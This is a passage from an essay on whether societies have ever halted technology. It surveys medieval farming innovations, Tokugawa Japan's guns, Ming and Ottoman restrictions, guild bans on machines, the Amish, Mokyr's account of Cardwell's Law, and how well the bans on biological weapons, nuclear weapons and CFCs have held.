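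The wrecks also show that shipbuilding changed as trade shrank. Roman shipwrights usually joined hull planks edge to edge with thousands of small wooden tongues, then added most of the frames. By the early sixth century, some builders in the eastern Mediterranean were setting up the frames first and nailing the planks to them, which took less skilled labour. Their successors developed this into the standard method for large European ships.

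Scholars disagree about how far the end of Roman rule was a disaster. In *The End of The Roman Empire*, Ward-Perkins argues for an abrupt collapse, against colleagues who describe a peaceful transformation. ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), an essay by the historian Bret Devereaux, reports that the argument for collapse has been regaining support among ancient historians. Neither side describes a standstill, since one sees steep decline and the other gradual change.

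### What people started making

The best-known case for medieval progress is Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), and its most important example is the heavy plough. Most Roman farmers used an ard, a light plough that scratches a groove in the soil. The heavy plough has one blade that cuts the soil vertically, another that cuts it horizontally, and a curved board that turns the slice over. On wet clay, this buries the weeds and forms ridges that drain the field. White argued that the plough let farmers cultivate the fertile clay of northern Europe and so feed more people and more towns.

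Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in 1963 for explaining whole societies by single inventions. White had also traced feudalism to the stirrup, a claim Sawyer thought the evidence could not support. Hilton objected that White might have reversed cause and effect with the plough, because a growing population could have driven farmers onto clay soil and made them adopt better equipment.

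Fifty years later, three economists tested White's claim. Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2013), in *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, compared 268 European regions between 500 and 1300. Clay soil formed long before anyone ploughed it, so population growth cannot have put it there, which answers Hilton's objection. If the plough mattered, regions with plenty of fertile clay should have pulled ahead once farmers adopted it, in about 1000. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is

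(clay regions after − clay regions before) − (other regions after − other regions before)

If clay regions grew from two towns to five, for example, while other regions grew from two to four, one of the new towns would be attributed to the plough. The study itself used the share of fertile clay in each region, and controlled for temperature, universities, access to the sea and a Roman past.

Andersen and colleagues estimated that the plough accounted for 14.3% of the growth in the density of cities between 900 and 1300, and for 7.7% of the growth in population density. As a check, they repeated the analysis with land suited to potatoes, which Europeans did not yet have, and found no significant effect. Their result for cities is more reliable, because the medieval population figures are partly guesses and the population result was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once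 they allowed for similarities between neighbouring regions.

They also had better data for 25 Danish counties, where they attributed 70.6% of the growth in towns to the plough. *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016), the published version, puts the Danish evidence first. The high figure is plausible for a country with so much clay, but 25 counties are a small sample, and anything else that favoured clay districts after 1000 would inflate the figure.

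So White was right that the plough mattered, but even on the larger European estimate it accounts for only about a seventh of the growth. The timing also limits the study's relevance to the argument about stasis. In the European data the effect on population appears only after 900, and in Denmark the effect on towns is clear only from about 1175. For most of More's five centuries, some farmers were still developing the plough and few had one.

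The heavy plough's development is hard to trace because its wooden parts rarely survive. Plough blades from south-eastern Europe become markedly lopsided between the seventh and tenth centuries, as they would if farmers were turning the soil to one side. A word for the plough appears in a Lombard law code of 643, and archaeologists at Lyminge in Kent found an iron plough blade buried in the seventh century. But fields with high ridges, which only a heavy plough could have made, date from about 1000 onwards.

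Richard Carrier, a historian of ancient science, objects that the Romans already made wide use of the heavy plough and the watermill. He is right about the mill. Roman engineers built a flour mill with 16 wheels at Barbegal, near Arles, in the second century. The evidence for the plough is much weaker. Andersen and colleagues mention three lopsided blades from Roman Britain, and nobody has found a Roman board for turning the soil.

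An old technology can be new to the people who adopt it. The Irish had never lived under Roman rule, but they built a tide mill at Nendrum monastery with timber cut in 619, according to its tree rings. The tide filled a pond, which then drained through the mill's wheel. In England, water milling seems to have lapsed after the Romans left, but the Domesday survey of 1086 recorded about 6,000 mills.

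Farmers also began to use their land differently. Many had left half of it unplanted each year so that the soil could recover. From the late eighth century, documents from the Frankish kingdoms describe a rotation of three fields, one sown in autumn, one sown in spring and one left fallow. On 600 acres, this raised the area under crops from 300 acres to 400. The spring field could also grow oats, which feed horses.

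The padded horse collar, which rests on the shoulders, let horses do more of the work. It reached Europe from Asia and appears in European pictures from about 800. Richard Lefebvre des Noëttes, a French cavalry officer, claimed in the 1930s that Roman harness half-strangled horses. In the 1970s Jean Spruytte built copies of ancient harness and found that horses could pull in them without choking, so the collar was a smaller advance than White's generation believed. It also spread slowly. In 1086 oxen still did nearly all the ploughing in England.

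Western Europeans between 500 and 1000 lost some techniques, recovered others and adopted several that the Romans had lacked or seldom used. Judging whether technology was stationary on balance requires weighing different kinds of gains and losses against each other, such as the spread of ploughs against the loss of heated bathhouses.

### Did the Church suppress technique?

O'Reilly used two stories to support his claim that people chose the dark ages. In the first, Saint Jerome dreamed in about 375 that a heavenly judge had him whipped for following Cicero rather than Christ. Jerome swore to give up pagan books, but he went on quoting pagan authors for decades. When Rufinus, a former friend, accused him of breaking his oath, he answered that nobody should hold him to a promise made in a dream. Even if Jerome had kept the oath, he would have given up only Latin literature, and potters had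 never learned to use a wheel by reading it.

The other story is true, but it happened in the eastern empire, which survived the fall of the western empire. A Christian mob murdered the mathematician Hypatia in Alexandria in 415. The church historian Socrates, who was alive at the time, blamed a political feud between two Christians, the bishop Cyril and the Roman governor Orestes, whom Hypatia was thought to be advising. Mathematics and philosophy continued in Alexandria for at least another century and a half. In the sixth century, John Philoponus, a Christian scholar in the city, argued against Aristotle that heavy objects do not fall much faster than light ones.

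Historians of science now mostly reject the idea that the Church suppressed ancient science. David Lindberg, in *The Beginnings of Western Science* (1992), described the Church as a patron that valued this learning mainly for its use to theology. Monks copied much of the Latin scientific writing that survives. One of them, Bede, explained the tides and the calendar in a textbook of 725 that schools used for centuries.

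O'Reilly's complaint is still partly right. Monasteries copied far more scripture than mathematics, and few people in the West could still read Greek, so most Western scholars had only fragments of Euclid until the twelfth century. But this was neglect, and it affected books more than crafts. White thought monks had encouraged machinery because their rule treated manual work as a duty. The mill at Nendrum is one example of what they built.

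No one could have imposed a standstill either, because the kings who divided the West after Rome fell could barely collect taxes. None of them is known to have tried to stop ploughs or mills from changing.

### The rest of the world

Technology kept advancing elsewhere. In China under the Tang dynasty (618 to 907), the monk Yi Xing and the engineer Liang Lingzan built a water-driven model of the heavens that also struck the hours, in 725. In 868, Chinese printers produced the *Diamond Sutra*, the oldest surviving printed book with a date. Around the same time, Chinese alchemists warned that a mixture containing sulphur and saltpetre, an early form of gunpowder, had burned their colleagues' hands and faces.

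From 750 the Abbasid caliphs ruled much of the Islamic world, mostly from Baghdad. Workshops there were making paper by the end of the eighth century, using a craft that had come from China through Central Asia. Al-Khwarizmi wrote his founding work on algebra in Baghdad in about 820. Around 850 three brothers, the Banu Musa, published designs for about a hundred devices, including fountains that changed shape and a flute that played by itself. Potters in Iraq invented a tin glaze while trying to match white porcelain imported from China.

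Some of this knowledge reached western Europe within More's five centuries. Muslims ruled much of Spain, and Córdoba was one of the largest cities in the world. The French monk Gerbert of Aurillac studied in Catalonia, near the border with Muslim Spain, in the 960s. He later taught arithmetic with counters marked with Arabic numerals, and became pope in 999.

The early Middle Ages are therefore a poor precedent for a world that decides to hold its technology still, or for Treder's scenario, in which the halt comes before the collapse. They are a much better precedent for how one region loses skills when its trade and government break down.

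## Have rulers and communities frozen technology on purpose?

Early medieval kings were too weak to freeze technology, but some later rulers deliberately restricted particular techniques, and a few of those restrictions lasted for centuries. The most famous case is Japan, which supposedly adopted guns, mastered them and then gave them up.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The story of Japan giving up guns comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth. As Watt (1979) retells it in *A Giant Step Back*, two Portuguese sailors brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making excellent copies. By 1575 a single army could take 10,000 gunners into battle. In 1603 the Tokugawa family established a military government, the shogunate, and the Japanese began to abandon the gun. Samurai, the hereditary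 warriors, had spent years mastering the sword and resented peasants who could shoot them after brief training. The shogunate made gunmaking a monopoly and permitted only a tiny output, and guns gradually went out of use. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived under Commodore Perry, and Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons.

Perrin concluded that people can control technology, and that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". A page from the Nippon Foundation presents Japan's experience as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Watt doubted that the experience of a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove such broad claims.

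Japanese historians have rejected the story itself since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their evidence, much of it from local records of village guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

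The shogunate did regulate guns strictly. Villagers needed permission to use one, and the village kept track of who had permission. Enomoto describes a man who lost his permit because his neighbours thought him selfish. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Lords and villagers also seem to have reached an informal understanding not to shoot each other, and they rarely broke it.

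Gunmaking declined much more than gun ownership. Smiths at Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by around 1700. The Japanese knew by 1643 of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, but they kept using matchlocks for another two centuries. According to Galindo García's *Tools and regalia* (2026), guns became farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for warriors. Neither use gave anyone much reason to improve the guns.

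This supports part of Perrin's case. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes the argument that once the shogunate had cut the regional lords off from new guns, it had no need to make any itself. But the controls were imperfect. According to a guide from Japan's transport and tourism ministry, MLIT, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to the town of Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a hidden works.

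Perrin was therefore wrong that the Japanese gave up guns, but under the shogunate they hardly improved them for two centuries. The shogunate had little reason to improve them, since Japan fought no foreign wars and no serious civil war between 1638 and 1853. Japan was not a no-growth economy either. Its population may have doubled in the seventeenth century, and farmers adopted new crops, tools and fertilisers. Japan's present gun laws originated in the American occupation after 1945, not under the shogunate.

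### Ming China and the sea

Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven Chinese expeditions across the Indian Ocean, the first with more than 27,000 men. The court then stopped the expeditions. Popular histories describe this as a decision to abandon ocean-going ships, and often add that by 1500 anyone who built a ship with more than two masts risked execution.

The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, partly to weaken pirates and political enemies on the coast, and the ban was still in force when Zheng He sailed. His expeditions were an expensive state enterprise. Many civil officials disliked the court eunuchs who ran them and wanted to spend the money on defending the northern border against the Mongols. The rule about masts applied to people who built large ships and took forbidden goods abroad in them. Shipwrights could still build ships for the coast, so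 they could keep their knowledge of how to make a hull.

Smugglers evaded the trade ban on a large scale. Merchants at Yuegang in Fujian province and on the island of Shuangyu near Ningbo dealt with Japanese and Portuguese traders, often with the backing of wealthy local families. In 1548 the official Zhu Wan destroyed the base at Shuangyu. The smugglers' allies had him dismissed, and he killed himself in 1550. The government blamed the pirate raids that followed on the Japanese, but many of the raiders were Chinese, including traders whose business the ban had made illegal. In 1567 the court began to license private voyages from Yuegang, though not to Japan.

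The ban had been law for almost two centuries without stopping the trade. The end of the state voyages had a more lasting effect, since no later Ming emperor sent out a comparable fleet. But China did not reject new techniques in general, and the Ming government was willing to learn from foreigners when it needed to fight them. Its forces fought Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese gunmakers were soon copying Portuguese cannon, as the historian Tonio Andrade describes in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016).

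### The Ottoman ban that may never have existed

You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* gives the popular version of another case, in which Sultan Bayezid II banned the printing press throughout the Ottoman Empire in 1485 and Selim I reinforced the ban in 1515. In this version, religious authorities feared errors in sacred texts, scribes feared for their income, and the ban lasted until the eighteenth century.

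Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces these decrees to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. The French traveller André Thevet gave an early version in 1584, about a century after the supposed first decree. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted the story, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. In a passage reproduced by Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban, and that Europeans were looking for an explanation of what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

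The Ottoman Empire did not ban printing completely. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In 1588 Sultan Murad III allowed Italian merchants to sell printed books in Arabic script. The authorities may still have discouraged Muslims from printing, since İbrahim Müteferrika opened the first Turkish-Muslim press only in 1727, with the support of Sultan Ahmed III.

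In *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, Titleman lists the explanations scholars have proposed for the delay in Ottoman printing, including decrees and scribes' opposition, but also a lack of customers and the difficulty of setting Arabic type, in which letters change shape depending on the letters next to them. *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital* cites the historian Christoph Neumann, who rejects the idea that Islam and printing were incompatible and doubts that the threat to scribes explains the delay.

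Between 1727 and 1800, printers in Istanbul produced about 13,000 copies, fewer than 200 a year, and their presses stood idle for long periods. This suggests that demand was weak, although Müteferrika's licence excluded religious books, which were probably the largest part of the market. The Ottomans were slow to adopt printing in Arabic script, but nobody has shown that a sultan froze it.

### Guilds, cities and the Luddites

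European town governments banned machines openly, usually because craftsmen asked them to. The ribbon loom, which let one worker weave many ribbons at once, faced some of the longest resistance. The Dutch authorities restricted it in 1639, then permitted it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, the Holy Roman Emperor forbade it throughout Germany in 1685, and the Hamburg senate had one burned in public. Charles VI renewed the imperial ban in 1719, which suggests that people were ignoring it, and Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765. According to an often repeated story, the council of Danzig had an inventor of the loom secretly killed in about 1579, but the story first appeared in print in 1636 and may not be true.

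These bans gave weavers elsewhere an advantage. In the 1660s the merchant Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled a ribbon loom from the Netherlands into Basel, which lay outside the emperor's authority. Local craftsmen objected, but the looms stayed, and Basel became rich by exporting silk ribbons.

Basel was less welcoming to inventors in other trades. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reports in *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) that Basel's master printers legally prevented Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts in 1772. In 1561 the council of Nuremberg made a coppersmith promise to sell his improved lathe only within his own craft, because the guild of red-metal turners objected to it.

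Some of these stories are unreliable. The blog wiser today (2011) repeats a claim that the scribes of Paris delayed printing there by 20 years. The first Paris press began work in 1470, so without that delay printing would have arrived in 1450, before Gutenberg had finished his Bible. Historians also disagree about guilds in general. S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that guilds spread techniques by training apprentices and journeymen who took their skills to other towns. Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *The European Guilds* (2019), puts more weight on the guilds' efforts to keep out competitors.

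In 1551 the English Parliament banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth and threatened the livelihoods of people who did this by hand. Mokyr considers the ban effective until the late eighteenth century. By then the government had grown less sympathetic to such laws, and Parliament repealed this one in 1809 after intense lobbying on both sides.

Two years later, textile workers known as Luddites began wrecking machines in the Midlands and the north. Mokyr cautions that hostility to new machinery was only part of their motive. Many in Nottinghamshire attacked knitting frames of a familiar type because employers were using them to make shoddy goods and cut wages. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking the frames a capital crime. Mokyr argues that Britain took the lead in the Industrial Revolution because its government consistently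 supported innovators, not because they had fewer opponents. But farm labourers slowed the spread of threshing machines by rioting in 1830. In the west of England, cloth workers resisted so effectively that the industry there lost ground to other regions.

### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group with roughly 400,000 members in North America, decide about technology more deliberately than any of these governments did. Each congregation of a few dozen families lives by an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules. Members usually try a new device before the congregation has a rule about it. Ministers and neighbours watch how it affects family life, and the congregation may then accept it, forbid it or allow it only in certain places. Members reaffirm the rules twice a year before communion. The congregation may excommunicate and shun baptised members who keep breaking them.

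In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes several compromises that the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have made with technology. Church leaders there banned telephones in the home in about 1910, fearing that calls would replace visits and bring the outside world into the family. Members later put shared telephones in sheds near their farms. They may use a tractor engine to drive machinery at the barn but not to pull a plough, because horses keep farms small and neighbours dependent on one another. They refuse electricity from the public grid but run many tools on compressed air.

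The Amish relinquish technology selectively and keep revising their choices, so the popular picture of them as people who stopped adopting new technology in the eighteenth century is wrong. When dairies began to insist in the 1960s that farmers cool milk in large tanks, the Lancaster Amish accepted tanks with diesel-powered refrigeration rather than lose their customers.

The Amish can make these choices because of the society around them. They buy steel, engines and medicines that they could not make, and their sick can go to modern hospitals. They refuse military service, but the United States Army protects them from invasion. In 1972 the Supreme Court let them end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. An independent country of Amish farmers would need another way to deter its neighbours, or would have to hope they were peaceful.

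The Amish population doubles about every 20 years because families are large and most children join the church. This growth qualifies Dafoe's argument that competition selects for powerful techniques. A community can do without many of them and still grow, as long as someone else handles the military competition.

### Cardwell's Law

The British historian Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Human Progress' *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*). Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, named this Cardwell's Law and proposed a mechanism for it.

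A new technique makes somebody's skill or equipment less valuable. The losers often work in the same trade, know one another and have a lot at stake, so they organise easily. The gains go mainly to consumers, each of whom may save only a few pennies. The losers cannot stop other people from buying the new product, so they turn to the government or to violence. If they fail, the innovators become the new incumbents, with their own skills and equipment to defend. Mokyr writes in *The Gifts of Athena*, as quoted in Reason's *Accelerating Change*, that technological progress "creates the very forces that eventually destroy it". For example, printers displaced scribes, and printers' guilds later obstructed better presses.

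Rivalry between states can undo a block on technology. SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012) reprints part of a 1993 essay in which Mokyr argued that European rulers feared losing inventors they mistreated and seeing a rival adopt any invention they suppressed. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, moved from England to France after weavers harassed him. Mokyr contrasted Europe with large closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state, which he thought could not sustain their creativity.

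Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulated a struggle in which pressure groups try to suppress successful inventions and political institutions adapt. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends up in stagnation that it cannot leave. When several economies compete, Cardwell's Law no longer holds for the world as a whole, even if it holds for each economy.

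A simpler calculation with invented figures shows why rivals matter. If an open economy has a 10% chance per decade of closing itself to new techniques and can never reopen, it will stay open for 100 years on average. Now suppose that a closed economy has a 50% chance per decade of reopening, as long as at least one rival is still open. Two economies that both start open will take about 490 years on average to be closed at the same time, and three will take about 2,500 years. Rivalry in this version delays universal stagnation for a very long time but does not prevent it.

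Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, takes up the same problem in *How Progress Ends* (2025). According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argues that centralised bureaucracies are good at adopting techniques that already exist elsewhere, but only decentralised systems can keep finding new ones. A country that grows by imitation may stall when nothing is left to copy, unless it loosens control. Elites who benefit from the old arrangement tend to resist this, and Frey finds that it has usually taken war to remove them.

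Frey also expects productivity to level off today, partly because language models did poorly between 2019 and 2024 on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test how well a system picks up unfamiliar skills. That result is out of date, since ARC Prize, which runs the test, has verified scores of about 98% on the original version in 2026. Frey's historical argument does not depend on this evidence.

### Do the cases fit?

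The ribbon loom fits Mokyr's account best. Weavers obtained the bans to protect their livelihoods, and a city outside the emperor's reach profited from ignoring the bans. Guns in Japan also fit well. Warring lords adopted them within a few decades, a government without rivals let them stagnate, and a foreign fleet ended the stagnation.

The other cases fit less well. Ming officials stopped the great voyages to save money and weaken a rival faction at court, not to protect anyone from better ships. The Ottomans had competitors in the Habsburgs, Venice and Persia, whom they fought for centuries, yet they took up printing in Arabic script very late. They adopted cannon early, so states may copy whatever helps them win the next war and overlook a technique whose military value is indirect. The Amish limit their own technology to preserve a way of life, and protecting someone's profits doesn't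 explain why they refuse to plough with tractors.

Mokyr himself gives other reasons for slow progress before the Industrial Revolution in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017). Population growth tended to absorb any gain in income, and rulers and invaders plundered successful regions. People also knew too little about why their techniques worked, in what he calls a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". An old society may therefore have had few inventions even if nobody suppressed them. Halting technology today would be much harder, because engineers who understand the principles behind a machine can often find another way to build it.

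### If there were no outside rival

Under a world government, humanity would resemble the single economy in Mokyr's simulation. Technology might then stagnate without anyone intending it, because each industry in turn would persuade the government to protect it, and no foreign competitors would overtake the protected industries.

Resistance from incumbents would be a poor substitute for relinquishment, because incumbents block what threatens their income, whether or not it is dangerous. The turners of Nuremberg, for example, objected to a lathe. A pharmaceutical company with enough influence might obstruct a cheaper vaccine while the government went on developing weapons to use against rebels, much as the shoguns kept their own guns even though they had good reason to fear guns.

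A world state would end foreign rivalry but not rivalry within its borders. Sendai built its secret gun works under a government that had already pacified the country, and Fujian merchants defied one of the most powerful bureaucracies of their time. Provinces, companies and factions would still gain by getting ahead of one another, so the halt would depend on how well the central government could watch and discipline them.

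Tokugawa Japan is the closest history has come to a world that holds technology still, but the shogunate halted only the improvement of weapons. Its peace lasted for 215 years after the rebellion of 1638. Foreign pressure, including Perry's arrival, then helped to end it, so nobody knows how much longer Japanese gunsmiths would otherwise have kept making matchlocks.

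## How well have modern bans on single technologies held?

The shoguns ruled every gunsmith whose work they restricted, but no authority today rules every country. Modern bans on single technologies therefore depend on treaties, national laws and professional rules. Some of these bans have failed badly, while others have lasted for decades among rival states. None of them tests a Full Stop, because research in other fields continued, but they show how well people can give up one technology at a time.

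### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a worldwide ban that would have covered research and allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

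The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members, now nearly 190, may not develop, make or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Whether a stock of anthrax is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it, which outsiders can rarely observe.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. By 1990, Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

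The first strong clue came from an accident in 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued over this explanation for years. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes. He fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to intelligence officers. British and American leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners visit the military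 laboratories, but talks on the visits broke down in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military sites had never opened to foreign visitors.

The largest known breach of the convention lasted about 17 years, and no procedure in the treaty uncovered it. The lack of inspections also made it harder for governments that complied to prove it. After Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States still had a secret programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception had not affected their decision to cheat.

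The US State Department (2025) asserts that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, and raises concerns about China and Iran. These are a rival government's judgements rather than findings by international inspectors. The department admits it struggles to distinguish some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work the convention forbids.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to negotiate a verification system in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying again since the review conference of 2022. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on about 93.5% of the text of its draft report by the end of August, some of it only informally. They had five working days left, in December, and still disagreed over whether any verification arrangements could be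 legally binding. Any one member can block the report, and Russia and Iran have raised objections. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute over exports, in which some countries want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. Even if the delegates finish on time, the draft provides only for more talks about verification, not for a body of inspectors.

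The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, has an inspection body. Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* counts more than 500 inspections in China alone by 2024. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that the world's last declared stockpile had been destroyed. But inspectors can most easily check what a government declares, and Syria used sarin against its own people in 2017, four years after joining the treaty and supposedly giving up its stocks.

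Despite the Soviet programme, biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events largely credits the convention, but the weapons also had serious military drawbacks. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them. The United States gave up little in the renunciation that Joy held up as an example, because it kept its nuclear weapons. Small groups have also found biological weapons harder to use than Joy expected. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 without killing anyone.

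### Nuclear weapons: fewer owners than people feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries may keep their weapons for the time being. The other members promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. This is fine-grained relinquishment, since the treaty forbids most countries to have nuclear weapons while still allowing them nuclear power.

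A nuclear programme is easier to find than a biological one, because it needs uranium or plutonium that only large, unusual plants can produce. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency discovered how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, member states agreed on stronger inspection powers, which many countries have since accepted.

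South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It made six bombs between the late 1970s and 1989 and had begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians add that the government did not want to leave the weapons to a future black-majority government. Engineers dismantled the bombs and destroyed the designs before South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk disclosed the programme to the public only in March 1993.

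Inspectors therefore had to confirm the dismantling of weapons they had never seen. Adolf von Baeckmann, Gary Dillon and Demetrius Perricos described the work in the *IAEA Bulletin* in 1995. The inspectors checked the amount of enriched uranium against the enrichment plant's operating records to see whether any was missing. They also examined the workshops and watched South Africans make two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. They found no sign of a hidden bomb. A biological programme would be far harder to check, because anyone who keeps a single vial can grow a new stock.

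Most governments that considered nuclear weapons stopped much earlier. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Restraint was often not fully voluntary. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop. Kennedy's figure is also a doubtful baseline, because he was warning about what might happen if governments did nothing.

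In 2004 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons. Since 1970 India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first. If 40 countries had been capable throughout, that would be roughly one new owner for every 550 country-years. That is a low rate for any one country, but if countries acted independently, a group of 40 would have only about a 3% chance of going 50 years without a new owner. People can live with a few more nuclear states, but a ban on a technology that could kill everyone the first time someone built it would have to be much more reliable.

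India, Pakistan and South Africa did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building their bombs, since India and Pakistan never joined and South Africa joined only afterwards. North Korea had joined, but it announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to build a sophisticated arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, so a country can learn civilian nuclear technology as a member and use that knowledge to build weapons after it leaves.

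The countries with nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They have cut the total from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that China and France are now adding to theirs. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that that year's conference, held after the United States and Israel had gone to war against Iran, failed to agree on a final document. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had failed too, but the treaty remains in force.

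### The gas that gave itself away

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a nearly complete ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has joined, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%.

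Self-interest greatly helped the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs to hold. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop and sell the replacements. Richer countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made joining more attractive as more countries joined. He also reported an American government estimate that the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. A country in that position has no reason to wait for its rivals, unlike the states in a prisoner's dilemma.

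Scientists can check compliance from the air itself. On average, a molecule of CFC-11, which foam makers valued, lasts about 52 years before sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys it. If the atmosphere holds *B* tonnes and that total changes by Δ*B* in a year, the amount people released is

*E* = *B*/52 + Δ*B*

With 5.5 million tonnes of the gas in the air, about 106,000 tonnes should disappear each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, about 56,000 tonnes must have entered the air that year. Researchers expected old foam and refrigerators to keep leaking the gas long after production stopped, but in steadily smaller amounts.

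Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that releases of CFC-11 after 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the most likely explanation was that somebody was making the gas illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam makers in China that year, and 18 factories in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

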